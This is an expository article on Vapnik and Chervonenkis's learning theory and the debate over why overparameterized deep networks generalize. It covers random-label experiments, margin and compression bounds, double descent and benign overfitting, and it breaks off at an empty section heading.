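# Vapnik's VC theory and the debate over why deep learning generalizes

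## What VC theory says about learning from examples

VC theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about prediction from examples. It gives conditions under which a model that fits the given examples will also do well on new ones. These conditions concern the whole set of models the learner chose from. The initials stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory in Moscow in the 1960s. Vapnik, a statistician, spent three decades at the Institute of Control Sciences there before moving to AT&T Bell Laboratories in the United States at the end of 1990. He also co-invented the support vector machine, a classification method that grew out of the theory.

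Since 2016, researchers have argued over what we can learn about deep learning from VC theory. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks with very large numbers of adjustable weights, and these networks often predict well in conditions where the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. This raises three separate questions: whether it counts against the theorems, whether it counts against using them to explain deep learning, and whether it bears on Vapnik, who has his own doubts about deep learning.

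### Capacity and VC dimension

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, introduce the subject with the example of a buyer who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Each mango already eaten is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and is labelled good or bad. A model is any rule that labels every point in the square, for instance a straight line with "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. The training error is the model's share of mistakes on the mangoes used to fit it, and the test error is its share of mistakes on new mangoes from the same source. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. The theory assumes only that old and new examples come independently from one probability distribution, which can be any distribution and need not be known.

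A low training error proves little by itself, because a rule can achieve it by memorizing the examples. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) illustrates too much capacity with a botanist with a photographic memory, who decides that a new tree is not a tree because its number of leaves differs from any she has seen. Her lazy brother, who calls anything green a tree, illustrates too little capacity. Capacity means how many different labellings of the data a set of models can produce, so it is a property of the set, not of the model the learner chooses.

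The VC dimension measures capacity as the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, it is three. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them by separating one corner from the other two or by leaving all three on the same side. No set of four points works. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Three points in a row cannot be labelled in every way either, but the definition requires only one set of three that can.

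The VC dimension of a class of models can differ from its number of parameters. The two are equal for a flat boundary in d dimensions, which has d + 1 adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of d + 1, so a line in the plane has three adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of 3. But Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, gives an example with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. The models are the waves sin(αx), where α is the adjustable number, and a model labels a point positive where the wave is above zero and negative elsewhere. The points to be labeled are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Burges's recipe for α starts from π and adds 10π if the first point should be negative, 100π if the second should, 1,000π if the third should, and so on. For example, if only the second of three points should be negative, α is 101π. The wave at the three points is then sin(10.1π),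 sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. The VC dimension is infinite because the recipe works for any labels and any number of points.

Even so, no wave of this kind gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels positive, positive, negative, positive. An infinite VC dimension requires only that, for every size, the models can label at least one set of points of that size in every possible way. A set of models can also have the opposite mismatch, with a huge number of parameters and a small VC dimension, and Vapnik thought this fact was more useful.

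### Uniform convergence

When someone chooses a model before seeing any data, its training error is the frequency of an event in independent trials, and the law of large numbers brings it close to the test error as examples accumulate. A learner, however, picks a model after seeing the data, because its training error is low, and that low error may be due to chance. A fair coin has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads ten times in a row. Among a thousand fair coins tossed ten times each, at least one will more likely than not land heads every time, though it is no different from the others. The remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for all the models in the set at once, and therefore for whichever one the learner picks.

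Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved a condition under which, as the sample grows, error on the sample approaches test error for all models in a set at once. Most sets of models are infinite, so one cannot just add up the chance of a misleading result over all of them. Their proof compares each model's error on the sample with its error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size, n, which avoids the unknown test error. Two models that give the same labels to these 2n points are interchangeable, so only the number of distinct labellings matters, and that number is finite.

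It can also be surprisingly small. If the models are cut-off points on a line, positive up to some value and negative beyond it, then ten points admit eleven labellings out of a conceivable 1,024. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that there is no middle ground. Either the models can produce all 2^r labellings of some r points for every r, or there is a first size k at which they fall short, and the number of labellings of r points never exceeds r^k + 1. Writing m(2n) for the largest number of labellings that the models can give to 2n points, they proved that, for n of at least 2/ε²,

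probability that some model's training and test error differ by more than ε ≤ 4 · m(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8).

If the VC dimension is finite, m(2n) grows only as a power of n. The exponential shrinks faster than m(2n) grows, so their product goes to zero. This holds for any distribution.

That is the "sufficient" half of the theorem. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had their results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) points out that the note contains two conditions for uniform convergence. One is sufficient for every distribution, and the other is both necessary and sufficient but depends on the distribution. For the "necessary" half, that a guarantee covering every distribution requires a finite VC dimension, Vapnik cites his 1974 book with Chervonenkis. Together, the two halves establish that finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient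 for a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution.

If the VC dimension is infinite, uniform convergence fails for some distributions, but not necessarily for the one a learner faces. The 1971 paper gives a test for a single distribution: uniform convergence holds exactly when the average logarithm of the number of ways the models can label n random examples, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. Applying the test requires knowing the distribution, and Vapnik noted that nobody had yet found a general method for turning partial knowledge of a distribution into usable bounds.

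Learning can succeed even where uniform convergence fails, because uniform convergence must hold for every model in the set, including models that no sensible procedure would return. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training example. It can fit any labels, so its VC dimension is infinite and the theory has no bound for it, yet it often predicts well. Burges writes that infinite capacity "does not guarantee poor performance". He also describes a "notebook classifier", which writes down the labels of the first m examples and gives every later one the same answer. With two equally common classes, it is wrong half the time on new examples. Both rules memorize, but only the nearest-neighbour rule exploits the fact that nearby points in much real data tend to share a label.

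Finite VC dimension is necessary for the worst-case guarantee, but Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly add that a model can generalize well without that guarantee. People on both sides of the later debate have blurred this distinction. For example, *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (Lee and Cherkassky, 2022), which defends the theory, goes too far in listing finite VC dimension as necessary and sufficient for good generalization.

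### The bound in numbers

The theory also yields figures for finite samples. When a model makes no mistakes on its training data, Vapnik's bound, with the confidence parameter that Lee and Cherkassky use, becomes

test error ≤ (4/n) · ( h · (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ½ ln n ),

where n is the number of training examples and h the VC dimension. The term with h in it is a cap on the logarithm of the number of labellings of 2n points, the real sample plus the imaginary one. The term ½ ln n comes from the confidence parameter, the chance that one accepts of the bound being wrong, here 4/√n.

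For a two-class task with 50,000 examples, that chance is just under 2%. If h is 100, ln(2n/h) + 1 is about 7.9, the whole bracket is about 796, and the bound is 6.4%, which is low enough to be useful. If h is 1,000, the bound is 44.9%. At about h = 1,140 it reaches 50%, which a coin toss can match. Above roughly h = 2,700 it passes 100% and is vacuous, because it allows any error rate.

The constants above are for the worst case. Lee and Cherkassky recommend smaller ones for real data, which lower the figure at h = 1,000 to about 29% and keep the bound from becoming vacuous until h is a little above 5,000. Another of Vapnik's bounds, given in Burges's tutorial, is weaker when h is small but doesn't become vacuous until h is about 0.37 times the number of examples, or about 18,500 here.

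For large neural networks the choice hardly matters. Most theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Van Erven's *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* (2026) states that the VC dimension of these networks grows in proportion to the number of weights, for fixed depth and ignoring logarithmic factors. It also grows with depth, and *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) cites an upper bound of order W · L · log W for W weights in L layers. Earlier lower bounds of nearly that size relied on specially designed architectures, but *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) proves one for a wide range of plain rectangular networks of a closely related type, whose VC dimension grows at the same rate as that of ReLU networks.

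So a network with a million weights has a VC dimension of about a million or more, and 50,000 examples are far too few for any of these bounds. Van Erven calls this the first glimpse of a mystery, because people train networks with far fewer examples than parameters, although in theory they need far more.

### Structural risk minimization

Vapnik's own recipe for controlling capacity is structural risk minimization. Arrange the models in nested sets, each containing the one before and each with a finite VC dimension. Find the best-fitting model in every set. Then keep the one with the lowest bound on its test error, counting both its training mistakes and the capacity of its set. For a model with training error R the bound is

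test error ≤ R + (ε/2) · (1 + √(1 + 4R/ε)),

where ε now stands for the right-hand side of the zero-error formula. With 50,000 examples, a model from a set with h = 100 that gets 5% of its training data wrong has a bound of about 15%. A perfect fit from a set with h = 1,000 has a bound of 45%. The rule selects the model that makes mistakes.

For neural networks, Vapnik describes building the nested sets by limiting the number of hidden units, which are in effect the features that the network computes from its input. One can also keep the architecture fixed and limit the size of the weights. Engineers already did this with weight decay, which minimizes the training error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

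The link between small weights and low capacity is clearest for flat boundaries. Suppose that such a boundary separates two classes with an empty strip, the margin, around it. If one scales the weights so that the nearest examples on either side score +1 and −1, the width of the strip is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Small weights therefore mean a wide strip, and a wide strip has fewer ways to pass between the points than a thin line has. For data inside a sphere of radius 1, Lee and Cherkassky give the resulting limit as

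h ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

where N is the number of features. If the squared weights sum to 50, the VC dimension is at most 51, whether there are a thousand features or a billion.

The support vector machine takes the second approach. It maps the data into a space with many features and picks the separating boundary with the widest margin. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, mentions polynomials of degree four or five in 200 inputs, which require a space of a billion dimensions. VC theory was thus never an objection to large numbers of parameters as such, and its most successful practical application used them freely. But some common support vector machines have an infinite VC dimension if one counts every boundary they could draw, and the width of the margin is known only after the data are seen. Burges wrote in 1998 that no theory yet guaranteed good generalization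 for them.

For neural networks, VC theory was taken as a warning against models too complex for their data. In 1992 Guyon, Boser and Vapnik wrote that classifiers with many adjustable parameters "likely learn the training set without error, but exhibit poor generalization". Vapnik repeated the warning in his 1999 overview, writing that a network too complex for the amount of data will overfit, and that avoiding this requires networks with a small VC dimension. Few designers calculated the bounds. Sterkenburg and colleagues, drawing on a standard deep-learning textbook from 2016, explain that the bounds were too loose for design work and served as an intellectual justification for habits such as regularization, which includes weight decay and other ways of constraining a model during training. By that reasoning, a practitioner in 2016 training a network with millions of weights on tens of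 thousands of examples should have expected it to memorize its training data and do badly on new data unless it was strongly regularized.

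## Networks that fit random labels, and the bounds that could not explain them

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that expectation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Their main network was a small version of Inception, an image-recognition design, with 1,649,402 weights. They trained it without weight decay by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The network reached zero training error and 14.25% test error. They then replaced every label with a random one and retrained the network with the same settings. Training error fell to zero again, and training took only modestly longer. Test error was 90.22%, about what guessing among ten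 classes gives.

A plain three-layer network with slightly more weights than Inception also fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, though its test error after training on the true labels was 47.61%. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. When the team randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

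Weight decay, the usual remedy for excess capacity, changed little. It lowered Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.25% to 13.97%, and the network could still fit the random ones. (AlexNet, an older design, did fail to fit random labels with weight decay on.)

If a network fits one random labelling, that is strong evidence that it can fit a large share of all possible labellings, because a random one would almost certainly fall outside a small share. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions, so its VC dimension is at least n. The construction uses d weights to project the points onto a line, which puts them in order. It then gives each of n hidden units a threshold, so that the first unit is active for every point, the second for every point but the first, and so on, until the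 last is active only for the last point. Finally, it sets the n output weights in turn. The first gives the first point its label, and each later weight corrects the next point without changing the earlier ones. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, the construction needs 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of what the Inception network had.

### What the experiments refute

A bound on the generalization gap that is computed from the set of models, the number of examples and the training algorithm, but not the labels, is the same for both Inception runs because they shared all three. But the gap was 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other. A bound that is valid for both must allow a gap of about 90 points, so it can't explain a gap of 14.

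This argument rules out VC dimension as an explanation, along with two related measures, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best model in the set can match coin-flip labels on the given inputs. For a network that fits random labels, it is close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. Uniform stability measures how much replacing a single training example can change a training algorithm's results. It is a worst case over all possible data, so it also doesn't depend on the actual labels.

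The experiments don't contradict the theorems of VC theory. Those theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error if the VC dimension is small relative to the number of examples, and the VC dimension of these networks is too large for the guarantee to apply. The random-label run illustrates why the condition is needed. A guarantee for every distribution has to cover images paired with random labels, and on that distribution this network's training error can't be used to predict its test error. The experiments do refute VC dimension as the explanation of why these networks predict well. They also count against the warning that Vapnik and his co-authors gave in 1992 about classifiers with many adjustable parameters.

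In *Vladimir Vapnik*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vapnik answered the complaint that his theory covers only the worst case. He recalled that after he came to the United States in 1990, somebody made this complaint and promised a "real case theory" to replace his, but he thought nobody had delivered one. He said he and Chervonenkis had also treated the best case, in which one knows the probability distribution, so mathematics covers both extremes. He said one can build models for the cases in between, but they won't be general, and a new case will need a new model.

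This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it does not explain why the networks generalize, because they fall in between. Knowing the distribution of the images would not help much either. The 1971 test for a single distribution still counts the ways a network can label a sample, and for a network that can fit nearly any labels on 50,000 real images, that count is close to the maximum. Like the VC dimension, the count does not depend on which labels are true.

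### Bounds that use the trained weights

The obvious repair was to measure the network that training produced. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) called any analysis based solely on counting labellings "doomed" and returned to the margin, the idea behind the support vector machine. For a network with several classes, the margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

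A large margin means little if the network simply multiplies everything by a large number, so one has to compare it with how sharply the scores can change. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms over all layers caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If that cap is low and the margin is high, an image has to change a lot before the network's answer does. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small confidence term, the bound is

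test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + ‖X‖ · R / (γn).

Here γ is any margin one chooses, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input values, and R is the product of the spectral norms times a correction for how far the weights are from a fixed reference point. The number of weights appears only inside a logarithm. Since ‖X‖ grows like the square root of n, the last term shrinks like 1/√n if R stays the same.

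This measure can distinguish random labels from true ones. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, its margins, divided by R and the size of the data, were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. By the same measure, CIFAR-10 was harder than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many methods have error rates of only about 1%. The method still relies on uniform convergence, because the inequality has to hold for all networks and all margins at once.

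### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexamples

R grows with the size of the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different numbers of examples, m, stopping each time when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to m, and the bounds from Bartlett and colleagues and from a similar paper grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. VC bounds are far too large for such networks, but they shrink as the training set grows.

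These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds were better with larger batches. So the experiment alone might only show that researchers had chosen the wrong norms. Nagarajan and Kolter make the stronger claim that in some cases no norm can work, because uniform convergence itself fails. Their simplest example is a linear classifier.

Each input has two parts. The first is a short signal that points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. The second is noise in D dimensions, where D is much larger than m. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label.

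With the sizes that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, one can follow the scores, where a positive score means a correct answer:

- On a new example the signal contributes 4. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing, so the total is about 4 and the answer is right.
- On a training example the signal again contributes 4, but the example's noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32. The total is about 36.
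- If one takes a training example and reverses the sign of its noise, the match turns into a mismatch. The total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

The classifier therefore has almost no test error, yet it misclassifies every example in the noise-flipped copy of its training set. Because the noise is symmetric, this copy is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform convergence bound has to hold on nearly every sample. It can exclude a small share of unlucky samples, but the flipped sets are too common to exclude. The bound therefore has to cover the classifier learned from the original set when it is evaluated on the flipped set. That classifier gets every example in the flipped set wrong, yet its test error is near zero. The gap between the two error rates is almost 1, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it nearly vacuous. Restricting the set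 of models to those the algorithm actually produces doesn't help, even though they all have tiny test error. This pairing of classifier and sample would never occur in practice, because a learner given the flipped set would have learned a different classifier.

The second case uses a real neural network, trained to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell steadily as points were added. Then they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were 60,000 of them. Pictures of the decision boundary suggest this happened because the boundary bulges outwards around each training point, far enough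 to take in the nearby part of the other sphere. Around a random new point, it runs between the spheres, as it should.

From this they conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which makes for good predictions, but full of tiny irregularities near the training data, which ruin uniform convergence. This remains a conjecture for networks trained on real images. Their argument does not cover training with explicit regularization such as weight decay, and it applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. In the flipped set, training error is higher than test error, whereas a user worries only about test error being higher. But they found that existing techniques, including some usually presented as one-sided, have the same problem.

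None of this contradicts Vapnik and Chervonenkis. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

### Bounds from compression

Some generalization bounds that predate the random-label argument also escape it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't explain why these networks generalize, but argues that other well-established bounds do, so understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

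The simplest of these bounds starts from a list of possible models. Before seeing the data, one gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The proof applies the law of large numbers to each model separately and divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the models in proportion to their weights. Models with larger weights get tighter guarantees. The length of the list doesn't enter the formula, so the list can include every neural network that a computer can store, since stored parameters have finite precision.

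A natural choice is to favour models with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C · ln 2 plus a small correction. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a file of 1,400 bits limits the gap to at most 10 percentage points, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The Inception network's weights take 6.6 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each, so the file would have to shrink more than 350-fold before the formula gave any guarantee.

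With random labels, no such compression is possible. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all must contain that much information. The bound is then vacuous, as it should be. With true labels, the network may compress to a much smaller file, so these bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do.

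PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. They are tighter when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the weights then need not be recorded so exactly. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights has a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. This is remarkably tight for a guarantee, given that Zhang and colleagues' unregularized Inception network had an actual test error of 14.25%.

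More broadly, Wilson recommends combining a very flexible set of models with a preference for simple ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. An example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises steeply with the power of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise. Wilson considers structural risk minimization a related but narrower approach. It also favors simplicity, but people have generally used it to choose a model of limited capacity, whereas Wilson accepts one that can fit any data.

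Researchers have since computed bounds of this kind for large language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. These bounds are on the average log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the actual next token a low probability, and a bound is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first that were not vacuous. Those bounds treated whole documents as the data points and required compressing the models so much that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous. They obtained bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights, after only rounding each weight to a few bits. Using tokens narrows the guarantee,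 which covers new continuations of the texts seen in training but not new texts.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the method. In a typical case from the paper, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so random guessing has a loss of about 11. If the model has one weight for every 20 training tokens and stores each weight in 3 bits, the bound on the generalization gap is about 1.8, on top of a training loss of about 2. Other methods give much weaker bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a model instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

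These results show that guarantees for very large models need not be vacuous. But the original puzzle was about networks with more weights than training examples, and a language model with one weight per 20 tokens isn't overparameterized. The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore better evidence on that puzzle than the language-model figures are.

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection also partly applies here. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights gives an excellent bound for the trimmed classifier, but they prove that the bound can't carry over to the original. They suspect that successful bounds for compressed networks also work by removing the irregularities. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the recent language-model bounds need no drastic compression. This is a good answer for anyone who wants a guarantee for the model they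 will actually use, but it doesn't fully explain generalization because it assumes that training produces compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, saying that the training curve is evidence that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

### Assessments in 2026

Two assessments from 2026 are less hopeful about bounds than Wilson is. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that neural networks generalize better than the classical theories "can guarantee or explain". They see a different kind of theory emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Like a branch of physics, it would follow the training process and predict averages accurately instead of proving worst-case limits. They want it to cover the cases between the extremes, which Vapnik thought no general theory could describe.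 They partly agree with him, since they expect their theory to break down in many small or specially constructed cases.

LawrenceC, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, first reviewed that paper with some scepticism but softened a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). Work on very wide networks changed LawrenceC's mind. It led to a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reusing them on a large one, a rare case of theory proving useful in practice. The post notes, however, that this work addresses different questions and does not resolve the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. It still calls their results "genuinely damning" for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches. That verdict is right for VC dimension but too sweeping for PAC-Bayes, because the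 random-label experiments don't rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter proved failure only in settings they had built for the purpose.

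## Double descent, benign overfitting and the VC reply

### The double-descent curve

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who changed the labels for a network of fixed size, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) varied the size of the model on fixed data and tracked its test error in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Textbooks drew the curve of test error against model size as a U, with the lowest error at an intermediate size.

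One of their models computes N random wave-shaped features of an image and trains only the N weights that combine them. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels. Up to 10,000 features, test error followed the U, falling and then rising. At 10,000, the interpolation threshold, the model fitted the training data perfectly but was useless on new digits. With more features, test error fell a second time, which gives double descent its name, and ended below the lowest point of the U. The best result came from the corresponding kernel method, which amounts to using infinitely many features.

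Two training examples are enough to show the cause. Suppose their features are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and their labels are 0 and 1. A model with two weights fits both exactly only if the weights are −100 and 100. They are this large because a difference of 0.01 in the second feature has to produce a difference of 1 in the label. The squared weights sum to 20,000, and a new example with features (1, 1.05) gets a score of 5. If the model also has a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, infinitely many weight settings fit. The minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, puts nearly all its weight on the new feature, and its squared weights sum to about 1.

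The same happens with n examples. With n features, only one solution fits the data exactly, including the noise, and its weights may have to be large. Adding another feature cannot raise the minimum norm, because the old solution still fits if the new feature is given zero weight. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm, multiplied by √N to adjust for the number of features N, fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother.

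Gradient descent can find the minimum-norm solution without being programmed to. In a linear model, each step adds multiples of training examples to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training examples. Only one such combination fits the data perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and it is the minimum-norm solution. This is a simple case of implicit bias, a training algorithm's unprogrammed tendency to reach some perfectly fitting models rather than others. An unregularized kernel method that fits MNIST in this way had a test error of 1.2%, and regularization did not improve it.

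Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a two-layer network on 4,000 images of digits. It peaked at about 40,000 weights, the number of examples times the number of classes. Nakkiran and colleagues then reported double descent in modern deep networks, work that the forum post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* calls a big advance. They also found that more data can make a model worse. For example, a linear model with 1,000 features is well past the threshold with 500 examples but right on it with 1,000.

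*Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a review, notes that the height and position of the double descent peak depend strongly on label noise, and that the peak can almost vanish in deep image classifiers with clean labels. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* traces the shape of the curve to work from the 1990s that applied statistical mechanics to linear classifiers.

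### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the curve has two descents because its horizontal axis joins two different scales. The clearest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which sort examples into "leaves" by a series of questions. They first enlarged the model by adding leaves to a single tree, then, once that tree could grow no further, by averaging more and more trees. Adding leaves alone gives an ordinary U or a curve that falls and levels off, and adding trees alone only lowers the error. The peak occurs where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

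In least squares the switch is hidden. They prove that the minimum-norm solution with more than n features is identical to an ordinary least-squares fit on n features constructed from the larger set. Past the threshold, then, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and adding features only improves the set from which those n are constructed.

They also propose a better way to count parameters. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. For example, a method that averages the labels of the 10 nearest neighbours among 10,000 examples gives each neighbour a weight of 1/10. The squared weights add up to 1/10, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 1,000 effective parameters. When a least-squares model interpolates, the count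 on its training inputs is n, because each example gets its own label back. On new inputs the count can be different, and it falls as the model grows past the interpolation threshold. With this count on the horizontal axis, the curves for trees, linear regression and boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) become U-shaped again.

The argument is convincing for these methods and removes the conflict with the textbook curve. It gives VC theory less support, because the effective count describes how one fitted model treats new inputs, whereas the VC dimension describes a whole set of models. Curth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Rademacher complexity, which also measures a whole set of models, could not explain why forests of trees generalize, because it was no lower for a forest than for a single tree. They deliberately left out deep networks, so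 it remains open whether using the effective count would restore the textbook curve there too.

### Benign overfitting

A model past the threshold fits the errors in its labels as well as the truth. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this does little harm to the minimum-norm solution. In their setting, each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise, and test error is the average squared difference between prediction and label. Even the best possible predictor has a test error equal to the variance of the noise. Overfitting is benign if the minimum-norm solution's test error is close to that variance.

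Whether it does depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Set the k strongest directions aside and define two effective ranks for the rest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions are all equally weak, both ranks equal their number, and if a few dominate, both are smaller. The dividing line k is the first point at which r_k is larger than n by some constant factor. Fitting the noise then raises test error by an amount of order

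noise variance × (k/n + n/R_k).

With 100 examples, one strong direction and 10,000 equal weak ones, the sum in brackets is 1/100 + 100/10,000, or 2%. With only 200 weak directions, the second term rises to 1/2, and overfitting is no longer benign.

The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The second arises because the model fits the noise in each training label by storing a multiple of that example's own random pattern across the weak directions. In 10,000 dimensions two random patterns are nearly perpendicular, and the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/10,000. Each of the 100 stored patterns therefore adds about 1/10,000 of the noise variance to the error on a new example, for a total of about 1%. The noise weights in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier were harmless on new examples for the same reason.

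If the weak directions have too much total variance, they also absorb the real pattern. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a version with a few useful features and a growing number of "junk" features whose total variance stays fixed. In the limit, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a model that uses only the useful features and is trained with a penalty on squared weights. The strength of that penalty equals the junk's total variance. With 100 examples and one useful feature of variance 1, the model keeps about 91% (100/110) of the correct weight if the junk's total variance is 10, and about 9% if it is 1,000.

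They also give a lower bound on the expected test error of every method that interpolates, including one that knows the distribution of the inputs. With Gaussian data, p directions and n examples, the error is at least (p − 1)/(p − 1 − n) times the floor. In the example above, this bound is 1.01 times the floor with 10,000 weak directions and twice the floor with 200. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more parameters than examples, which is the opposite of the old advice.

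Bartlett, Long and colleagues found that when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions, overfitting is benign for only a narrow range of distributions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between Gaussian and other data when the chosen solution minimizes a different measure of size, such as the sum of the absolute weights. The theorems prove that a model can fit noise and still predict well, but they concern linear models. Zhang and colleagues saw test error rise steadily as they randomized more labels, which suggests that overfitting was not fully benign in their networks.

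### Uniform convergence for models that fit perfectly

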